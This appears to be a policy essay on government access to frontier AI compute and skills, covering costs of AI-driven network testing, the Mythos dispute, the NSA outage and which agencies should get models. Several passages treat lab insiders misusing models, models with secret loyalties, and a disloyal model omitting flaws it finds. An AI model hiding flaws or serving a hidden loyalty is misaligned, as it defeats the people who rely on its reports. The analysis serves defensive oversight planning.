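The US government has reportedly already worried about getting enough computing power from a lab. In April 2026 about 50 organisations, including the NSA, had access to Mythos, and Anthropic planned to add roughly 70 more. On April 29 an administration official said the White House opposed the plan, as Lowenkron and Anderson reported in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*. Officials had security concerns and, according to The Wall Street Journal's sources, also worried that Anthropic didn't have enough computing power to serve the additional organisations without making Mythos less useful to the government.

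David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, and other officials believed that Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Anthropic had signed deals for more, but the machines would take time to arrive. A company spokesperson disputed that capacity was limited, saying "Compute is not a constraint" in a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

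Those accounts include no figures for Mythos, so it is hard to say who was right. If 50 equal users had shared a fixed pool of machines, expanding to 120 would have cut each one's share to 42% of what it had been. But the pool was probably not fixed, since Anthropic could have moved machines from its public models or its own research. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that Anthropic was considering a new funding round partly to pay for the infrastructure to run Mythos at scale. Both sides may have been right, because Anthropic could serve everyone only by giving up something else.

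The White House had no specific legal power to block the expansion, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request and accepted a worse relationship with the administration. A contract that reserved machines for the NSA would not have resolved officials' security objection, but it would have dealt with the worry about computing power less restrictively, by letting the 70 newcomers share whatever capacity was left.

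### Checking 1,000 systems

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has published results that help to estimate how much computing power defensive work needs. In November 2026 it tasked OpenAI models with breaking into Zero Energy, a simulated company network. AISI had deliberately left a way into some of its earlier test networks, but it left none in Zero Energy and gave it stronger security, according to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

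Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts at the test. The median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model, succeeded in all 11 attempts that it finished, but its median attempt took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

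Suppose an agency has GPT-6.2 Astra attack 1,000 of its own systems once each, so that the agency can fix whatever the model exploits. At $168 a system, this costs $168,000. It takes 15,400 hours of running time, which is 21 months if the agency tests one system at a time and six or seven days if it tests 100 at once.

The estimate depends on several assumptions:

1. A real system costs about as much to attack as Zero Energy.
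2. The average cost is close to the median.
3. One attempt per system is enough.
4. The agency gets the model without its cyber safeguards, as AISI did.

The first is doubtful. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that Zero Energy is smaller than most corporate networks and has no cloud systems or real users, which gives an intruder fewer ways in but also less to search. No security team was watching for intruders, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. Trials on working networks would give more accurate price estimates. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes some that the UK has begun.

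The average could also be well above the median if a few systems take a very long time. One attempt is enough for an attacker, who needs only one way in, but a defender has to find the others too.

A more cautious budget might allow ten attempts per system at ten times the cost each. That comes to $16.8 million, or about $200 million a year if the agency repeats the exercise every month to keep up with new software and models. The yearly total is more than twice the annual budget that the Institute for Progress recommends for CAISI, but small by the standards of federal spending.

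The same test indicates how much computing power a better model saves. With GPT-6 Astra, the basic check would cost $429,000 and take nearly three times as long. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the check might find nothing, although AISI thinks that model could have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. An agency with an older model can partly compensate by buying more computing power, but the cost may rise steeply.

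### Ten thousand agents for 88 hours

In September 2026, OpenAI showed how much computing power a lab can direct at one problem. Its agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. About 10,000 agents worked at once, finishing 88 hours after the first ones started. That is up to 880,000 agent-hours, or 100 years of work for a single agent. The true figure is probably lower, because some agents joined partway through, when OpenAI moved them from other problems.

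OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how staff divided the agents into groups, gave the groups different versions of the problem, and encouraged them to try different approaches. Nearly 100 agents first settled a related question, about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then passed their solution to the agents working on the main problem. From time to time it used Codex, its coding agent, to collect each group's most useful ideas and share them with the others. Thousands of agents could explore at the same time, but some of the exploration had to wait for earlier results.

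The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on the Navier–Stokes problem, an average of 410,000 a second. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The Navier–Stokes tokens would account for $6.5 million of that. The calculation leaves out the text the agents read. The internal model was also considerably more capable than GPT-6 Astra and may be more expensive to run.

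For $6.5 million, an agency could buy nearly 39,000 attempts at the Zero Energy network. Many US agencies could afford that, but they would have trouble getting the machines at short notice. OpenAI started the day it heard a rumour that someone else had solved two such problems, and within days it had moved agents from less promising work. An agency with a contract for 100 agents would need 8,800 hours, or about a year, even if the work could be divided perfectly among them. By then the lab would probably be using a better model.

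### Which tasks run short of computing power?

Lab insiders could direct the same resources at the government. Suppose the plotters in the earlier hypothetical attack ran 10,000 agents for 88 hours against ten government systems. Each system would face 88,000 agent-hours, compared with 15.4 hours in the agency's basic check. AISI has found that agents given more computing power can solve harder tasks, so the insiders would probably find flaws the agency had missed.

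The agency can protect itself without matching them hour for hour. Say a flaw takes 1,000 agent-hours to find on average, and the chance of finding it is the same in every hour. After h hours of searching, the chance that the agency has found it is

1 − e^(−h/1,000)

Ten attempts of 15.4 hours each, or 154 hours in total, would give the agency a 14% chance of finding the flaw, but 3,000 hours would give it a 95% chance. The insiders, with 88,000 hours, are almost certain to find the flaw, but an agency with 3,000 hours would probably have found it too and could have repaired it. Some flaws will be harder to find, and the insiders will keep their advantage on those.

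A run that size would also be difficult to hide from colleagues, unless the plotters included the people who allocate the company's machines.

GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $11 an hour in the UK test, so a search of 3,000 hours costs $33,000 per system. The table compares this with the other jobs. The cost of the fluid problem without viscosity is an estimate based on about $7 an agent-hour, the rate implied by Willison's calculation.

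| Job | Agent-hours | Rough cost | Time with 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic check of 1,000 systems | 15,400 | $168,000 | 6 days |
| Fluid problem without viscosity | 5,000 | $37,000 | 2 days |
| Navier–Stokes problem | 880,000 | $6.5 million | 1 year |
| Thorough search of 1,000 systems | 3 million | $33 million | 3.4 years |

The thorough search would cost $33 million, which is modest for a government, so money is not the main obstacle. The search would take 100 agents more than three years, but 10,000 agents could finish it in less than two weeks. The agency could shorten the job by starting with its most important systems and by searching shared software only once.

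Computing power is therefore the main limit on thoroughly defending many systems and on open-ended research, especially into breaking encryption. Both matter for restraining insiders. The labs thought they could plausibly break encryption with enough computing power, and an NSA team with the same model but a hundredth of the machines might learn of such a break long after the lab did.

Monitoring could also require a lot of computing power. If officials wanted to check everything that agents wrote during a run like OpenAI's, a model would have to read 130 billion tokens. Reading takes less computation than writing, and a smaller model might do most of it, but the amount needed would grow with the lab's own use.

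Much of officials' work needs far less computing power. An official who asks a model how a company might fight a new regulation, or whether its safety report makes sense, may need a few agents for an afternoon. A first check of an agency's networks also takes little. For these jobs, permission to use the model and staff who know what to ask are scarcer than chips.

### How much capacity do the labs have?

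AI companies usually describe their computing capacity by how much electricity their data centres can draw. In April 2026 Anthropic announced an agreement with Amazon for up to 5 gigawatts, with nearly 1 gigawatt due to be running by the end of the year. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Anthropic was already using more than a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. OpenAI had signed contracts for 10 gigawatts by about the same time, according to Transformer, though contracted capacity can take years to come online.

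These totals include both training and inference, and a lab can shift many of its machines between the two. They are an upper limit on what a lab could devote to running its models, but it may use much less for that on a given day.

Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for access to two of its computing clusters, according to *Meet the father of Claude* on the investor site inter.capital, which attributes the figure to a SpaceX share-offering document. That is about $1.7 million an hour. The basic check of 1,000 systems would cost as much as six minutes of this one contract, the Navier–Stokes run about four hours, and the cautious $200 million programme of monthly checks about five days. The comparison is rough because it sets public prices for using a model against the cost of renting machines. Still, a leading lab could serve a serious government programme without giving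 up much of its capacity, provided it had agreed beforehand.

Computing power on government networks may limit use more than computing power at the labs. An agency can't send details of a classified system to a lab's ordinary data centre, so it needs machines that meet the right security standards. The Pentagon has permission to run several companies' models on classified networks, but it still needs enough chips there to run them. An agency could have thousands of AI agents available for public software but only a handful for its most sensitive systems.

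### Reserved capacity, priority or ownership

An agency could pay a lab to keep machines reserved for it, whether or not it uses them. At about $10 an agent-hour, a price between the two estimates above, reserving enough for 100 agents would cost about $9 million a year, and enough for 10,000 would cost about $880 million. Reserving capacity for 100 makes sense for steady work such as regular network checks. If the agency needed 10,000 agents only a few times a year, reserving capacity for them would be wasteful, since paying by use for four runs as big as OpenAI's would cost about $35 million.

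The contract would have to specify exactly what the lab must reserve. A fixed number of chips will run fewer agents if the next model is larger, and a fixed number of tokens is less useful if the lab delivers them slowly. A better measure might be a percentage of the computing power that the lab's own staff use to run models. If staff had 50,000 agents, 2% would give the agency 1,000, and if staff doubled their use, the agency's allocation would double too. This would keep the agency from falling proportionally further behind, though officials could enforce it only if they knew how much computing power the staff were using. The America First Policy Institute's proposed reports would include the computing power that companies use to run undisclosed models, which is most of what officials would need.

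A reservation is also only as secure as the lab's own supply. Either side can end the SpaceX contract with 90 days' notice, according to inter.capital. An agency should have a claim on the lab's overall capacity rather than on one set of rented machines.

Priority during shortages suits large, rare jobs better. The agency would pay only for what it used, but the lab would serve it before other users when machines ran short. The agency could get this priority through a contract or through laws that let the government go first.

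The hard part is deciding who has to wait when computing power is short. If the lab cuts off banks and power companies, it weakens other defenders, which was the drawback of the White House's position on Mythos. If it takes the machines from its own research, the government gains computing power and the insiders lose some. Taking from research first is better for restraining insiders, but a lab will resist it most strongly because research is how it stays ahead. The lab could also deny that there was a shortage, so the contract would need a measurable trigger, such as how long the agency's jobs have waited.

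A government that ran the models on its own computers could work on secret material without the company watching or switching the service off. It could buy new computers or use existing ones, such as those at the national laboratories. But new facilities take years to build, chips become outdated quickly, and expensive machines may sit unused between emergencies. Engineers might also have to adapt the models, since Anthropic runs Claude largely on Amazon's chips and a government might own a different kind.

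Owning the computers doesn't help the government much unless the lab hands over the model's weights. Without them, the government could run only models with openly published weights. AISI found in summer 2026 that leading open models had about the same cyber abilities as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Open models would be a useful reserve if a lab cut off service, but relying on them would leave the government further behind the insiders than the public is.

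The arrangements work best together. A government could own enough machines for its most secret work, reserve a modest share of each leading lab's capacity for daily use, and have priority for occasional very large jobs. It would then seldom pay for idle chips and would keep some capacity if a company refused to cooperate.

In NSPM-11, the Trump administration ordered the president's science adviser and budget director to draw up a roadmap for giving all parts of the national security enterprise "adequate access to advanced computing resources". They were to work with the secretaries of war and energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA director. The roadmap should include new high-security facilities able to run the next generation of AI at scale, and a range for testing AI on national security tasks.

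The deadline was September 3, 2026. It is unclear whether officials met it, and the memo doesn't require them to publish the roadmap. The memo also doesn't define "adequate", which could mean enough machines to run a chatbot for every analyst or enough to repeat OpenAI's 10,000-agent run on classified data. The facilities also depend on Congress appropriating the money. Even with the money, construction would take so long that agencies would have to run the next few generations of models mostly on machines that the labs and their cloud suppliers control.

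## Can government agencies put the models to good use?

Officials who have the newest model and enough computers to run it still have to turn its answers into something useful, such as a repaired network. Management researchers call this kind of ability absorptive capacity, which *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) defined as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it to commercial ends. Public agencies need the same ability, though their ends are different.

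Cohen and Levinthal argue that absorptive capacity depends largely on what people already know. They cite an experiment in which students who had already learned the programming language Pascal learned another, LISP, much more effectively. Similarly, firms that do their own research are better at using other people's. People learn by practising on many related problems, so a brief introduction isn't enough. The knowledge also has to reach the staff who can apply it. Since learning builds on earlier learning, a firm that invests too late may never catch up.

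If the same is true of government, agencies need to learn to use frontier models before lab insiders look threatening. The theory may be too pessimistic about AI, though, because beginners can ask the model itself for help, which they couldn't do with most earlier technologies.

### From a new model to a repaired network

An agency that wants to use a lab's latest model to find and fix flaws in its own networks first has to learn what the model can do. Many organisations leave this to what Cohen and Levinthal call gatekeepers, a few specialists who follow outside developments and explain them to colleagues. That can fail when technology changes quickly and nobody knows in advance who could use a discovery. For example, an AI office might try a new model on report writing and never learn that the network team could have used it to find flaws. In such conditions, Cohen and Levinthal recommend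 exposing a fairly broad range of staff to new developments.

Next, security staff have to clear the model for use. In June 2026, OpenAI expected ChatGPT to reach GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI service, in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*). It arrived on August 31 "after months of security testing" (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). That delay alone was nearly as long as the two-month lead Anthropic's staff had over the public, and the clearance covered only unclassified work.

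The agency then has to connect the model to its code, data and networks. This causes delays because different offices control different systems and material can't move freely between classification levels. Trump tried to reduce this problem in NSPM-11 by telling defence, energy and intelligence leaders to start sharing data and models across secure networks within 120 days.

Staff also need training in which jobs to give an AI agent, how to describe those jobs and when to distrust the results. Managers must give them time away from other work to practise, and some of what they learn will be out of date when the next model comes out.

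The agency must then check what the model finds. SANS (2026), a cybersecurity training organisation, reports that AI-assisted discovery has helped some organisations fix critical flaws, but others have received so many unfiltered reports that it was counterproductive. An experienced engineer may need hours to decide whether a reported flaw is real and dangerous, and a model can produce reports much faster.

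Finally, a supplier may need to write a fix, and the agency must test it, shut down the affected systems, install it and restart them. In the spring of 2026, officials and experts debated whether federal agencies should have to install fixes within days instead of weeks. ThreatBeat's *Cyber Briefing* (2026) reports that many experts doubted a shorter deadline alone would speed up repairs, and thought it might sometimes slow them down.

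### How much do agencies use AI?

By the available counts, agencies have adopted AI quickly. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reported in July 2025 that 11 agencies listed 1,110 uses of AI in 2024, up from 571 in 2023. Uses of generative AI, which produces text, images or code, rose from 32 to 282, or from 6% of the total to 25%, according to ExecutiveGov.

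The sample probably overstates adoption across the government, because GAO chose agencies that had already reported using generative AI. It also leaves out the Defense Department, which doesn't have to submit a list. And a single entry could be a small pilot or a tool that thousands of people use every day.

GAO's *Agencies Should Collect and Apply Lessons Learned to Improve Future Procurements* (2026) covers 13 AI purchases by federal agencies, including facial recognition for airport security and chatbots for the Air Force. According to k4i's *Federal Agencies Are Buying AI Fast—and Making Expensive Mistakes*, the recurring problems included too little access to experts, purchasing schedules that did not match the pace of AI development, and difficulty with testing. GAO recommended that four agencies systematically record what they learned from each purchase. If they don't, the next office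 to buy a model may repeat the same mistakes, and the government's ability to absorb and use new models will grow slowly even as its spending rises.

The Pentagon has the most impressive usage figures. It launched GenAI.mil in December 2025, and *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026) reports that about 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it by September 2026. About 500,000, or one in six personnel, used it nearly every day. Before the second Trump administration, only about 80,000 people in the department had used generative AI. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gives a weekly figure of more than 2 million, which is inconsistent with a total of 1.7 million unless the two officials counted users differently or one of the numbers was out of date.

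Most of this work has little to do with restraining a lab. The Pentagon introduced the service to help with back-office tasks, and in June its leaders were encouraging staff to use it for reports to Congress (Hale 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). But routine use may still help, because someone who has spent a year checking a chatbot's drafts has probably learned something about how models go wrong, just as the students who knew Pascal found LISP easier. The benefit will be larger for people who have used models on code and networks.

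None of these counts shows whether staff did better work, and their own opinions may not either. Anthropic's employees, for example, probably overestimated how much AI sped them up. An agency could learn more by giving the newest model to a random half of its network teams, leaving the other half with the previous model, and comparing how many serious flaws each group had repaired after two months. Counting repairs instead of discoveries matters because a known flaw still leaves the agency vulnerable until it is fixed.

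### The outage at the NSA

On November 17, 2026, the NSA's internal network for classified communication went down. The agency said it was carrying out "scheduled routine maintenance", as Tucker and Toropin reported in *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down* (2026). Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said that some systems did not restart as expected after staff installed fixes for PHP, a programming language that runs many of the world's websites. AI had helped find the PHP flaws, according to Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*.

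AI's role in the outages is less certain than that of patching. Matishak (2026) reported in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* that on the second day of the outage it was still unknown whether AI or a person had found the flaw. One of Matishak's sources confirmed Clayton's account of the maintenance. At a House hearing the same day, Clayton and other officials repeatedly blamed patching for that month's outages but didn't say that AI had found the flaws, as Starks (2026) noted in *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities*.

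The NSA closed its campus to most employees on the first evening and staggered their arrival the next day, because logins put the most strain on the network. The network appeared to be working again by November 20 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say*). The NSA said its most important capabilities had kept working throughout, so the failure was expensive and embarrassing but apparently not dangerous.

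The timing is more informative, because the agency was still installing critical PHP patches on at least one important network 27 days after NSA (2026) publicly recommended them on October 21. It may, sensibly, have patched more exposed systems first. But the NSA has some of the government's best computer specialists, so most agencies would probably take longer.

Private companies have had similar trouble. Banks, like the NSA, reportedly told Congress that rushed fixes for flaws found by AI had contributed to the outages (Stanciuc, 2026, *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*). Microsoft traced part of its own outage to a defect in a network fix it had begun installing over the summer, though it said AI was not the cause.

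Patching slowly is risky too. Grantham-Philips and colleagues write that Google found hackers using language models to identify flaws from the published patches that fix them. Once a supplier publishes a patch, anyone who has not installed it becomes an easier target. Clayton and the other witnesses told Congress they had seen no sign of adversaries exploiting the time that patching takes, but insiders with a frontier model might be harder to detect.

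### When repairs can't keep up

Suppose a model finds 100 real flaws a week in an agency's systems and the staff can repair 40 a week. After nine weeks, 540 flaws remain open. Searching twice as fast would leave 1,440 open, while repairing twice as fast would leave 180. The agency should therefore spend its next dollar on repairs, or on working out which open flaws are the most dangerous. It must also protect the list of flaws, because an intruder who stole it would know where the agency's systems are weak.

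Early access still helps an agency like this, because it can start repairs earlier. The table roughly estimates the benefit for a single flaw that only the newest model can find. The nine-week wait is the lag estimated for Anthropic, and the four weeks for installing a fix come from the NSA's experience with PHP. The other numbers are guesses.

| Step | Model arrives at public release | Guaranteed government use | Guaranteed use with advance clearance |
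|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the model | 9 weeks | 0 | 0 |
| Clearing and connecting it | 8 weeks | 8 weeks | 1 week |
| Searching and checking | 3 weeks | 3 weeks | 3 weeks |
| Installing the fix | 4 weeks | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Total | 24 weeks | 15 weeks | 8 weeks |

With advance clearance, the agency approves a company's service once, connects it to the right systems, and then makes only a short check whenever the company replaces the model. On these numbers, this saves seven weeks, almost as much as guaranteed use. But a short check could miss problems that the old model didn't have, including a secret loyalty. For the first few weeks, an agency could limit the damage by letting a new model read code but not change it.

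### Hiring, training and a talent reserve

Agencies could shorten several of these steps by employing more people who understand AI. In NSPM-11, Trump told agencies to use special hiring and pay rules to recruit technical AI staff faster. These rules could help most with checking and repair, where work often has to wait for a few skilled people. But the government has also been losing such people. CISA's staff and budget have been cut deeply, and at the November hearing members of both parties pressed Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, to hire more staff. Starks reports that Mullin had no update on the pace of hiring.

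The memo also set out plans for an AI National Security Strategic Reserve, a pool of outside experts who would help the government when needed. A reserve could help in an emergency, such as a lab discovering thousands of serious flaws at once. But Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) calls the idea "novel and untested", and points to slow security clearances, conflicts over intellectual property and competition from private salaries. The personnel director had until October 3 to "initiate efforts to establish" the reserve, which the director could have done without recruiting anyone.

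Reservists would also have to learn an agency's systems before they could help much. Cohen and Levinthal stress that useful knowledge includes knowing who in the organisation understands what. Even a brilliant engineer who arrives during a crisis won't know which old server controls the payroll, or whom to call before switching it off. Regular exercises with the permanent staff would help, but would take reservists away from their employers more often.

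For existing staff, Trump ordered a curriculum on AI for national security, also due by October 3. The curriculum is supposed to keep them informed about the current frontier, including what the best models can and can't do. A course can't do this for long if the students use only older models. Guaranteed use would let them practise on the models they are learning about, and Cohen and Levinthal's emphasis on repeated practice suggests this would teach them more than lectures would.

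When IFP first recommended a budget of $84 million for CAISI, it also recommended a staff of 184. That is about $457,000 per person, which would have to cover salaries, computing power and outside contracts. IFP considers CAISI's autonomy even more important than its size, and wants it to have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official.

A larger CAISI would mainly help with the first step, knowing what a model can do. It could test each new model once and share the results with every agency, which is cheaper than having each agency test it. IFP also proposes that the NSA send CAISI data on how productive AI is in its codebreaking work, so that tests reflect real use. But CAISI couldn't repair the Treasury's servers, so if Congress funded only the testers, agencies would get better warnings about flaws without being able to fix them any faster.

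### Engineers on loan from the lab

An agency can get skilled people most quickly by borrowing them from the company that built the model, as the NSA reportedly has from Anthropic. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, reports that the borrowed engineers work on offensive cyber operations. According to Small Wars Journal, they help evaluate commercial models and make them more secure for government use. Both could be true, but the second job creates a more direct conflict of interest, because the engineers would be helping the NSA evaluate their own employer's product.

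Borrowed engineers know things that are hard to write down, such as which instructions work best and when the model tends to stop too early. They could save an agency months of trial and error. But they are also what Cohen and Levinthal call gatekeepers, people who translate outside knowledge for their colleagues, and an organisation that relies on a few of them may never learn enough to manage without them.

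Company engineers also weaken the agency's independence in less obvious ways. Those who help the NSA search for flaws will learn what it looks for and what it tends to overlook, which a plotter at Anthropic would want to know. They may also honestly trust their company's model more than an outsider would. And the company could recall them during a dispute. Even if the contract terms required by NSPM-11 stop a company from disabling its AI, losing the only people who can run the system well would be much like losing part of it.

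How much it matters that the engineers work for the lab depends on the job. It matters little if the NSA uses Anthropic's engineers to break into foreign networks. But if it uses them to decide whether Anthropic is hiding a capability, it has almost no check on the company. Defending US networks falls in between, because the same repairs keep out both foreign spies and lab insiders, but only the insiders might have an ally among the engineers making the repairs.

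An agency could get much of the benefit with less risk by having the engineers teach instead of doing the work. Government employees would run the searches, keep the results to themselves and do all the evaluation of the company and its models. Stays should be short, and the agency could test whether the teaching worked by having its own staff repeat a search after the engineers had left. Bringing in engineers from several labs would also make the agency less dependent on any one lab. A rival's engineer might be especially keen to find faults in Anthropic's model, though the agency would have to guard against exaggeration.

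The talent reserve raises the same problem on a larger scale. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), it would consist of top experts from outside government. Many of these experts probably work for the leading labs or own shares in them. Reservists from universities and security firms would be more independent but usually less experienced with the newest models. If reservists disclosed their employers and shareholdings, an agency could at least keep them away from work that concerns those companies.

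IFP suggests sending people in the opposite direction, with CAISI posting its own staff inside the labs. They would see the newest research projects and how experts use the newest models every day, then bring those skills back to government. This looks like a better check on insiders, because the government pays these staff and can tell them what to look for. They might still go easy on a company that could later offer them a much better-paid job, so their contracts would need a waiting period before they could accept one.

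### Will better models make up for unskilled users?

Agencies may not need much skill, because better models need less help. In the UK test described earlier, OpenAI's newest model broke into a well-defended simulated network without human assistance. Pentagon staff had used GenAI.mil to create 100,000 agents by April 2026, according to Harper, so setting one up evidently doesn't require a specialist. Nobody has said how many of those agents were useful, however. Mullin told Congress that CISA could meet its mission despite the cuts because of "new technology", but didn't name the technology.

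Better models will probably make clever prompting less valuable, and so reduce one of the advantages that lab staff have over officials. These models may help unskilled users the most. A small agency that could never have hired a good security engineer might get a decent search of its networks by asking a model in plain English.

Agencies would find it harder to do without people who can judge the results. An official who doesn't understand a network can't tell a thorough search from a superficial one, and is the least likely to notice if a disloyal model leaves out a flaw. The official could ask a second company's model to check the first, but someone must still decide what to do when the two models disagree.

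Better models also do little to shorten the procedural delays. In the table, a model that made searching and checking instantaneous would reduce the total under guaranteed use from 15 weeks to 12, all of it spent clearing the model and installing the fix. AI could also speed up repairs by writing fixes and testing them on a copy of the network before they are installed on the real one. The cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos told Grantham-Philips and colleagues that, for now, AI is not quite as good at fixing bugs as at exploiting them. If that changes, an agency may need only hours to produce and test a fix, but an official with the authority to shut down a working system will still have to agree to do so.

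## Which agencies and branches of government should have access?

Who should have the right to use the labs' models from the first day depends on the purpose. Hacking abilities should probably go first to the few agencies that can repair networks, whereas strategic abilities are safer if all three branches get them at the same time. The public bodies best prepared to use the models, such as the NSA, answer to the president, while Congress, which could check the president, works mostly with ordinary chatbots.

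### Recipients for each kind of ability

Forethought would decide who gets access to a model based on what the model can do. For military research, it would allow few users but several overseers. Companies would do such work only under government supervision, and both the executive and the legislature would oversee any project inside government. Factories would also need oversight. For example, if the owners of an automated drone plant could quickly and discreetly switch to making weapons, Forethought would have officials watch the plant closely, whatever it makes now.

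Access to the models' hacking abilities would go first to the people who secure critical systems, especially those at AI companies, in the military and in the bodies that oversee the companies. Others would get access once the most important systems were safe. Access to AI research abilities would go to staff on several of a company's teams, to auditors and to AI safety institutes, so that nobody could build a secret loyalty too sophisticated for the others to detect. Forethought adds that no small group of executives should have much more computing power for this research than everyone else.

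Forethought would make strategic abilities public wherever possible. A company that kept them private would have to share them with its board, many of its employees, auditors, and people from several parties in both the executive and legislative branches, among others. They would get the same access as the company's executives. If even that was too risky, they would at least see logs of how others used the model.

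| Ability | Forethought's recipients | Recipients under current US policy |
|---|---|---|
| Military research | Few users, with executive and legislative oversight | Military and intelligence agencies, accountable to their own chiefs |
| Hacking | Defenders of critical systems, then others | Executive agencies for up to 30 days, then approved partners |
| AI research | Staff on several teams, auditors, AI safety institutes | CAISI, for testing |
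| Strategy and persuasion | The public, or else several branches and all parties | National security staff |

Forethought and the Trump administration agree most about hacking and least about strategy. According to the White House text, Trump addressed NSPM-11 to 15 officials, all in the executive branch, and made commanders and agency heads responsible for lawful use. Executive Order 14409 is slightly more open because it offers covered models to "the Federal Government", which could include Congress and the courts. However, executive officials run the framework and set its terms. The Federal Register text also makes access subject to nondisclosure requirements. Depending on how officials write these requirements, they could discourage an agency from telling a congressional committee what a model can do.

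### Agencies that defend networks

The NSA can probably do more with a new model than any other agency. It could search classified networks for flaws, judge whether a lab's claims about codebreaking are plausible, and look for intruders who are already using the flaws it finds. But it has a reason to keep some flaws secret for spying. It is also poorly placed to investigate a lab's staff, because US law restricts its surveillance of Americans.

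CISA could protect more of the country, because it works with civilian agencies, hospitals and utilities, and it can order civilian agencies to install fixes. But it is short of staff, and at first it also lacked clear instructions for using Mythos Preview. *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on June 17 that CISA had received the model about a week earlier, but that the White House had not set clear parameters for its use. *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported a similar complaint from technology leaders at other agencies. A guarantee should therefore include standing permission to use each new model for certain tasks, such as searching an agency's own code.

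The Treasury knows which banks and payment systems matter most, and it leads the clearinghouse for software flaws, so it could quickly warn the right people. It has far fewer security engineers than the NSA and would often need help to confirm what a model had found. That help may be slow to arrive. *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US* (Whitford, 2026) describes an apparent lack of coordination between civilian and intelligence agencies. Giving the model to three agencies achieves much less if they don't share the flaws they find.

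### The NSA as judge and user

The director of the NSA decides which models count as covered, and therefore which models the NSA may receive early. Trump widened the agency's role in NSPM-11. The director helps produce standard methods for testing national security AI, and the agency's AI Security Center helps companies protect their models, which may include vetting their staff. The same agency could end up writing the tests for a model, evaluating it, using it, and helping to protect the company that built it.

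This arrangement makes sense because the NSA understands hacking better than any civilian agency does, and a test based on secret methods of attack needs people cleared to see them. But an agency that wants to use the models may not judge them neutrally. If it sets a low threshold, it gets more models early. If it already has a private deal with a company, it might prefer to leave a model off the list, and CISA and the Treasury would then have no claim to it under the framework.

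Suppose a model scores 61 on the classified benchmark. The framework's agencies can ask for it if the threshold is 60 but not if it is 65, though even then the company may lend it to the NSA. Outsiders who don't know the scores or the threshold can't tell whether the director chose 65 for a good reason. The officials the director must consult can't overrule the decision.

Involving a second agency could reduce this conflict. The NSA would keep its access and still contribute its expertise, but it could no longer decide alone. CAISI could run the same benchmark with cleared staff, and CISA could appeal if the NSA left out a model that CISA needed. The intelligence committees of Congress could receive the scores and be told of any disagreement.

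### Testers, soldiers and investigators

CAISI could check whether the government's copy of a model performs as well as the company says. But it can't force a company to cooperate, and it is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary could suppress an unwelcome result. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes CAISI's mandate as reoriented around national security. That may make CAISI more useful to the NSA but less useful as an independent evaluator.

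The military needs the models to protect its networks and weapons, which plotters might try to hijack. But it has little legal role in policing an American company, and it would be the most dangerous recipient if its leaders abused a model. Forethought's safeguards for the military concern weapons more than chatbots. They are meant to keep any one person from controlling enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup. Commanders could divide the weapons among many officers, or using large groups of them could require approval from several people, with a court able to veto unlawful orders. Forethought also suggests, more tentatively, banning autonomous weapons from firing on citizens at home.

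The FBI could use a frontier model to trace a break-in or to read the huge volume of logs it might seize from a lab. In Executive Order 14409, Trump told the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. But investigators need a reason to suspect someone, and they would not get one from the model unless they used it to monitor people broadly, which would create a new danger. The FBI also answers to the attorney general, who answers to the president.

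Financial regulators could look for insiders who profit from an unreleased model. For example, an engineer might use the model to find a serious flaw in a bank's software, then bet against the bank's shares before anyone else knew. Regulators have the trading records but would need help connecting a trade to what the model could do. Access on the first day matters less for them, because the records are kept and a model released two months later could still analyse them.

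### What Congress can use now

Congress can demand documents, question executives under oath, withhold money and change the law. With a frontier model, its staff could check an agency's claims against thousands of pages of evidence, or look for ways a company might evade a bill while there is still time to amend it. They now have to do most of this with much weaker tools.

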